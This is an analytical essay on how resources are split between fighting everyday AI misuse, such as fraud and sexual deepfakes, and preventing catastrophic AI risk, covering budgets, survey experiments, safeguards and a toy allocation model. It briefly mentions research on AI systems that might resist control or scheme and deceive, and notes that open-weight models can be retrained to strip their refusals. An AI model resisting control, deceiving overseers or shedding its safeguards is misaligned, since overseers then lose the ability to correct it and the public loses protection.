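Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute tests advanced models for dangers such as loss of control, cyberattacks and help with weapons. When it was renamed, it also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study the use of AI for crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute therefore works on both everyday misuse and catastrophic risk. Its budget is about £66 million a year, but it does not appear to publish the criminal misuse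 team's share.

Britain spends far more on fighting fraud of all kinds. The House of Commons Justice Committee reported in 2022 that fraud made up about 40% of crime but received only 2% of police funding. Police funding in England and Wales was up to £16.9 billion that year, so fraud received about £340 million, five times the institute's budget. But most of that money goes on fraud that doesn't involve AI. If spending on AI fraud matched AI's 4.3% share of the losses reported to the FBI, it would be about £15 million, less than a quarter of the institute's budget.

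The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It focuses on national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in 2024. The Federal Trade Commission's budget that year was about $426 million, although that also paid for its work on competition and privacy.

These budgets reflect history more than how governments rank the two harms. Police forces and consumer agencies fought fraud long before AI, while public bodies that test AI models are only a few years old. A full count of spending on catastrophe would also include pandemic preparation, since vaccines and disease surveillance would help against an epidemic whether or not AI contributed to it.

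### Philanthropic funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has long been the largest philanthropic funder of work on catastrophic AI risk. In early 2025 it offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in a single call for proposals. It also funds work to prevent pandemics.

Funders concerned with present harms tend to spread their money over many subjects. In October 2025, ten American foundations, including the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network, launched Humanity AI with $500 million over five years. That is $100 million a year, but the programme covers democracy, education, work and culture as well as security, so only part could go towards preventing misuse. The OpenAI Foundation's plans are even harder to classify, because it committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience" that same month without publishing how the money would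 be split between them.

Fraud prevention depends less on charity because banks and other companies have their own reasons to pay for it. British banks, for example, have had to reimburse most victims of payment scams since October 2024. Comparing only philanthropic grants would therefore make society's effort against fraud look much smaller than it is.

### Total effort and its division

Headcounts, publications and Anthropic's computing figures all put safety at well below a fifth of AI companies' total effort. These measures are flawed, but the true share is unlikely to be anywhere near half.

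Most likely, the companies' published research leans towards catastrophic risk, while everyday misuse gets more of the daily work of filtering and closing accounts. Nobody outside the companies can tell which of these efforts is larger. None of these figures can establish that the industry neglects one kind of harm for the sake of the other, though a particular company may do so.

Better records of computing power could help. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log the purpose and computing power of every job it runs, and publish the totals. They designed the scheme to verify a slowdown in AI development, so the published figures would separate work on capabilities from everything else. But their example log includes a model that detects misuse, and a company that kept such records could add up its spending on filters with little extra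 work.

Dean and Larsen think strict auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points, the error would be as large as the whole safety share Anthropic reported for July. Computing records would also miss most of investigators' work, which depends far more on staff time than on chips. To show how it divides its effort, a company would have to publish staff numbers too, with separate totals for fraud, sexual abuse, weapons and loss of control, and another for people who work on several of these.

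## Does effort against one kind of harm come at the expense of the other?

In survey experiments, headlines about AI wiping out humanity did not consistently make people worry less about the harm AI already does. The experiments did not measure whether work on catastrophe takes staff and money away from work on everyday misuse. That depends partly on how many safeguards work against both kinds of harm, and on who else is working on each.

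### The claim that catastrophe is a distraction

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the "Distraction Argument" that talent, funding and attention are limited, so a field that concentrates on unlikely but enormous risks has less left for harm that is already happening, much of it to marginalised people.

Critics have suggested two ways in which talk of catastrophic AI risk could come at the expense of work on everyday harms. Nature argued in a 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build it, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus similarly argues in *No, Anderson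 Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that a decade of warnings has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful.

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX all called for slower AI development. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, replied that talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms, whether or not they believe their warnings. Her examples include data centres and the use of AI in war, and other critics mention bias, privacy and lost jobs. Fraud and sexual abuse are only a small part of what these writers mean by present harm, so talk of extinction could distract from bias without distracting from scams.

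AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) is milder. The organisation takes long-term risks seriously but thinks that superintelligence gets too much attention when existing models already need urgent regulation.

*Nature and the machines*, a reply to the editorial, objects that the journal never considered the consequences of being wrong. If the danger is real, telling people to stop discussing it could be a terrible mistake. That is a good reason to keep discussing catastrophe, but it does not show that the discussion leaves present victims no worse off.

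### Testing the claim on the public

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, five about its immediate harms, or five about its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

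The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. They also raised ratings for immediate harms by 0.18 and 0.12, although the 0.12 increase was not significant after correction for multiple hypothesis testing. If attention to extinction crowded out concern about present harm, the ratings for immediate harms should have fallen.

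The second study did find some sign of distraction. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The result narrowly missed significance after the correction, which was needed because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies and a few would probably look significant by chance. The third study repeated the test with more people and found a rise of 0.11. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a small distraction effect is possible but one as large as 0.42 is unlikely.

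In all groups, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. But the experiments measured the effect of reading five headlines in a survey, which is a much weaker exposure than months of news coverage. Marcus reproduces a September 2026 post, with 37 million views, in which an Anthropic employee put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%. Ratings also don't force a choice. A participant can give both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but a company with one vacancy has to decide which kind the new hire will work on.

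### Testing it on searches, grants and laws

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the distraction argument into steps and find most of them unsupported. They point out that the release of ChatGPT could explain both the growing talk of extinction and the rise in generative AI investment, which grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They also doubt that the talk gave technology executives their influence over policy, since powerful industries usually have such influence anyway. One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks, but readers can check each step themselves.

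Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on an analysis from 2023, when extinction risk first became a major news topic. It compared Google searches for extinction risk with searches for 14 subjects related to present harms, such as algorithmic bias and the researchers who study it. For ten of the 14, it found no effect distinguishable from zero. Interest in extinction risk was associated with somewhat less interest in copyright and slightly less in AI ethics, but with more interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. These estimates adjust for changes in general interest in AI, but they assume that no other factor drove both kinds of search. According to the analysis, some other factors probably did.

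The same analysis also covered grants. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. The increase is reassuring about the worst fears, but foundations plan grants months ahead, so a slower decline in funding would not have shown up yet. The analyst works in AI governance and is closer to the side that worries about extinction.

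Swoboda and colleagues point out that California's governor signed bills against deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. That example is out of date, because California has since passed SB 53, its law on catastrophic risk. Congress has also passed the Take It Down Act against sexual deepfakes, so legislators have acted on both kinds of harm.

Research papers show a similar pattern. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Between 2020 and 2025, papers on AI safety rose from 34 a year to 1,282, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. Papers on AI ethics, which covers bias, privacy and misinformation, rose from 318 to 1,213 and stayed at 5% to 7% of the total. But at the seven conferences that do not specialise in ethics, the ethics share had fallen to 4.2% by 2025. The growth in safety research did not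 make ethics research shrink overall, although ethics research might have grown faster without it.

### Public attention is different from staff and money

None of this evidence shows how a company or government divides its budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the survey experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise or regulators' attention. AI companies do not publish figures that would answer these questions.

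The two kinds of work compete for money when they share a fixed safety budget. Hiring a biologist may then mean employing one fewer fraud investigator, but the fraud team loses nothing if the company pays for the biologist by spending less on advertising. Safety gets well under a fifth of the leading companies' effort, so they could expand both kinds of work a great deal by doing less of other things. Over a month or two, though, a manager has to divide the existing staff between the two.

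Britain's AI Security Institute is a rare official body that has openly narrowed its subject. According to LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*, its original task covered everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. In *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), the minister responsible told a parliamentary committee that the renamed institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept everyday crime in its remit alongside catastrophic risk, but not bias, which is also a present harm. The minister said other work in government was addressing bias, so the change does not prove that total effort against it fell.

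### The opposite complaint

Some people who worry mainly about catastrophe think it is their money that is being misdirected. A donor wants to prevent a disaster involving very powerful future AI, but researchers can experiment only on existing models. So the donor pays them to test today's chatbots, look for ways around their refusals and monitor their behaviour. An AI company needs most of that work done anyway before it can sell the product.

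Suppose a charity spends $1 million on testing a new model, and the company would otherwise have spent $800,000 on similar tests. The charity has added only $200,000 of testing, and the company can spend its $800,000 on making its next model more capable. Companies probably have more reason to pay for such work themselves since the break-in at Hugging Face, so charity money would replace even more of their own spending.

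Silva and Oduro's figures give this complaint some support. Of the 2,182 safety papers they found, only 28 were mainly about controlling AI systems that might resist, detecting scheming and deception, testing for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Nearly three-quarters were about interpretability, attacks on models' safeguards, or training models to behave as intended.

But the 28 papers are a low estimate of the work that could help prevent a catastrophe, because Silva and Oduro gave each paper a single main subject. A method for seeing why a model gave a bad answer, for example, might one day reveal a model that is hiding its aims. How much today's research helps depends on how closely future systems resemble current ones, which nobody knows. A donor can still ask whether the company would have paid for the project itself.

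### Safeguards that work against both, and safeguards that don't

Work on one kind of harm takes the least away from work on the other when the same safeguard reduces both. The table lists three such shared safeguards and three that work mainly against one kind of harm.

| Safeguard | Against everyday misuse | Against catastrophic misuse | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account monitoring | Strong, because scammers repeat themselves | Useful against long projects, weak against a single question | Less privacy, and some mistaken bans |
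| Identity checks | Make it harder to return after a ban | Let a company reserve risky answers for known researchers | Effort, less privacy, and exclusion of people without documents |
| General filters on requests and replies | Block obvious scams and sexual images | Block obvious requests for help with weapons | Some refusals of innocent requests |
| Biology classifiers | Almost none | Block detailed help with dangerous viruses | Refusals that fall mostly on biologists and students |
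| Protection of model weights | Little, since scammers have other tools | Stops thieves from running a powerful model without safeguards | Almost none directly, but slower and dearer work for the company |
| Image matching | Finds known abuse images | None | Scans of private files, and a few false matches |

The "weights" are the model's parameters. Image matching turns each known abuse picture into a short code and compares it with the codes of new uploads. It can quickly find copies of a known picture, but not newly generated fakes, because their codes aren't on the list.

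The same filters on requests and replies can catch both kinds of harm because the two often have the same origin. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the text they learned from.

A shared filter still needs different settings for different harms. Suppose a company receives 10 million requests for business emails, and one in 20 comes from a scammer. A filter that catches 90% of the scammers' requests and wrongly blocks 1% of everyone else's would block 450,000 requests from scammers and 95,000 from honest users, or about one honest request for every five from scammers. Now suppose the company also receives 10 million questions about viruses, and one in a million comes from someone planning an attack. The same filter would block nine questions from attackers and about 100,000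 from honest users, or about 11,000 honest questions for every one from an attacker. These numbers are invented, but a filter for a very rare crime tends to block mostly innocent people.

The biology filter may still be worth having, because a single attacker could do so much harm. Identity checks can help it block fewer legitimate questions, since a company that knows a user works at a hospital laboratory can let the questions through. A company that has built these checks for biologists could also use them to keep banned scammers out, at little extra cost.

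### Why the larger risk need not get the next dollar

Suppose the harm that remains after some amount of effort follows this formula:

remaining harm = L × e^(−kx)

L is the harm with no effort, x is the amount of effort, and k is how well the effort works. If k is 0.05, each unit of effort removes about 5% of the remaining harm, so the first units remove the most.

Take a budget of 100 units. Fraud starts with L = 8 and k = 0.05, and catastrophe starts with L = 100. All these numbers are invented, though 8 and 100 echo the estimates in billions of dollars for American scam losses and AI-assisted epidemics. The best split depends heavily on k for catastrophe:

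| k for catastrophe | Harm prevented by the first unit on fraud | Harm prevented by the first unit on catastrophe | Best split, fraud to catastrophe | Harm left, fraud and catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | About 0.4 | About 2 | 6 to 94 | 6 and 15 |
| 0.0005 | About 0.4 | About 0.05 | 42 to 58 | 1 and 97 |

The first unit of effort prevents roughly L × k of harm. When k for catastrophe is 0.02, the first 80 units should go to catastrophe, and fraud should get a share only after that. When k is 0.0005, catastrophe is still more than 12 times as large as fraud, but about the first 42 units should go to fraud because each prevents more harm there. After that, the easy gains against fraud are gone, and nearly all the remaining effort should go to catastrophe.

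A funder may not know which value of k is right. If both are equally likely, the best split is about 14 to 86, much closer to the first answer than to the second. The choice matters most if work on catastrophe is effective, so the funder should give that possibility more weight in the decision.

The formula also implies that a shared safeguard prevents more harm than a specialised one if it is, on average, more than half as effective against each kind of harm. At the best split, one more unit of effort prevents the same amount of harm whether it goes to fraud or to catastrophe. A shared safeguard that is 60% as effective as a specialised one against each therefore prevents 120% as much harm in total.

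In practice, safety work doesn't always follow such a smooth curve. Protecting model weights may achieve little until a company has closed every easy way to steal them, so the first million dollars could prevent less harm than the tenth. Giving a project like that a small share of the budget may be worse than giving it nothing.

### Who is best placed to act

An AI company also has to consider what others are doing about fraud. Banks can delay a suspicious payment, phone companies can block calls from faked numbers, social networks can remove scam advertisements, and police can arrest the people behind them. These measures work whether or not the scammer used AI, so they also protect people from the larger part of fraud that does not seem to involve it.

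Suppose these other organisations have already put 40 units of effort into fraud. In the second case above, where k for catastrophe is only 0.0005, the AI company's best split then changes from 42 on fraud and 58 on catastrophe to about 3 and 97, even though neither risk has changed in size. The company should leave most fraud work to the others because they have already made the easiest gains. This illustrates *neglectedness*, the idea that effort does more good where few others are working.

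A related idea is comparative advantage, which means each organisation should do the work it is best at compared with its other options. Suppose an engineer at an AI company could prevent either $3 million of fraud or $4 million of expected epidemic harm in a year. An engineer at a bank could prevent either $5 million of fraud or almost no epidemic harm. If both split their time equally, together they prevent about $4 million of fraud and $2 million of epidemic harm. If the AI company's engineer works only on epidemics and the bank's only on fraud, they prevent more of both, with $5 million of fraud and $4 million of epidemic harm prevented.

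Only AI developers can test a model before its release, keep its weights secret or stop it from answering a question about viruses. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can also help defend against an epidemic by checking their customers, but banks can do almost nothing about one.

This division of labour works less well for open-weight models, because the developer loses control of them at release and users can retrain them to remove their refusals. Scammers who lose access to a company's chatbot can switch to one of these models, so the company prevents less fraud than the number of scammers it blocks suggests. That strengthens the case for leaving fraud to banks and phone companies. To prevent catastrophic misuse, the developer of an open-weight model has to act before release, by removing dangerous material from the training data, testing the model thoroughly or deciding not to publish it.

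The Grok case shows that developers are sometimes the best defence against everyday misuse too. The same company ran the chatbot and the social network where the pictures appeared. Banks could not help because there was no payment to block, and regulators were still investigating months after the company's restrictions had sharply reduced the number of images. A rule that left everyday misuse to others would have failed to protect the women and children in those pictures. For each harm, it makes more sense to ask who can stop it with the least effort and whether they are doing so.

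### What should count as AI safety?

The dispute over resources is also about what "AI safety" means, because funders have to decide which work qualifies. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the field should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They reject a narrower definition, common among researchers and organisations in the field, that limits it to catastrophes caused by future systems.

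Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to the narrow definition of safety for two main reasons. It leaves out much of what safety researchers do, since most technical work uses existing models and would apply to small harms as well as large ones. It also gives some projects priority before anyone has compared their merits. A cheap way to prevent a great deal of fraud would rank below an expensive project with little chance of preventing a catastrophe, only because the second project counts as safety work. They add that companies could use the narrow definition to talk about safety while resisting rules on the products they sell now.

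*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) adds a political reason. People who think safety is only about extinction, and doubt that AI could cause it, may oppose safety measures altogether. Company policies already differ on where to draw the line between the two kinds of harm. Silva and Oduro found that most of the leading developers' frameworks have no trigger for discrimination, but the chip company NVIDIA's covers unlawful discrimination "at scale" and the AI company Cohere's covers discriminatory results in ordinary use.

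In response to the worry that a broad AI safety field would neglect catastrophe, Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority. That work would still come first if it prevents more harm than other work, though they suspect that it does not.

People who rely on neglectedness can answer that this assumes funders are good at judging merit. A team that fights scams can report how many accounts it closed last month, and its customers will notice if it does badly. But a team working to prevent an epidemic may have nothing to show for ten years, even if its work is excellent. The anti-scam team therefore has an advantage in an open competition that has little to do with how much harm it prevents. A separate budget for preventing catastrophes would protect the epidemic team and also help with the complaint that donors' money drifts into ordinary product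 testing.

That is a good argument for separate budgets, but it does not require a narrow definition of safety. Some everyday harms are neglected too. Banks have their own reasons to fight fraud, but a girl whose classmates share a fake sexual picture of her is often not a customer of the company that made the tool. Nobody has to reimburse her, and the company may earn money from the users who abuse her. By the same reasoning, work against sexual abuse could also deserve a protected budget.
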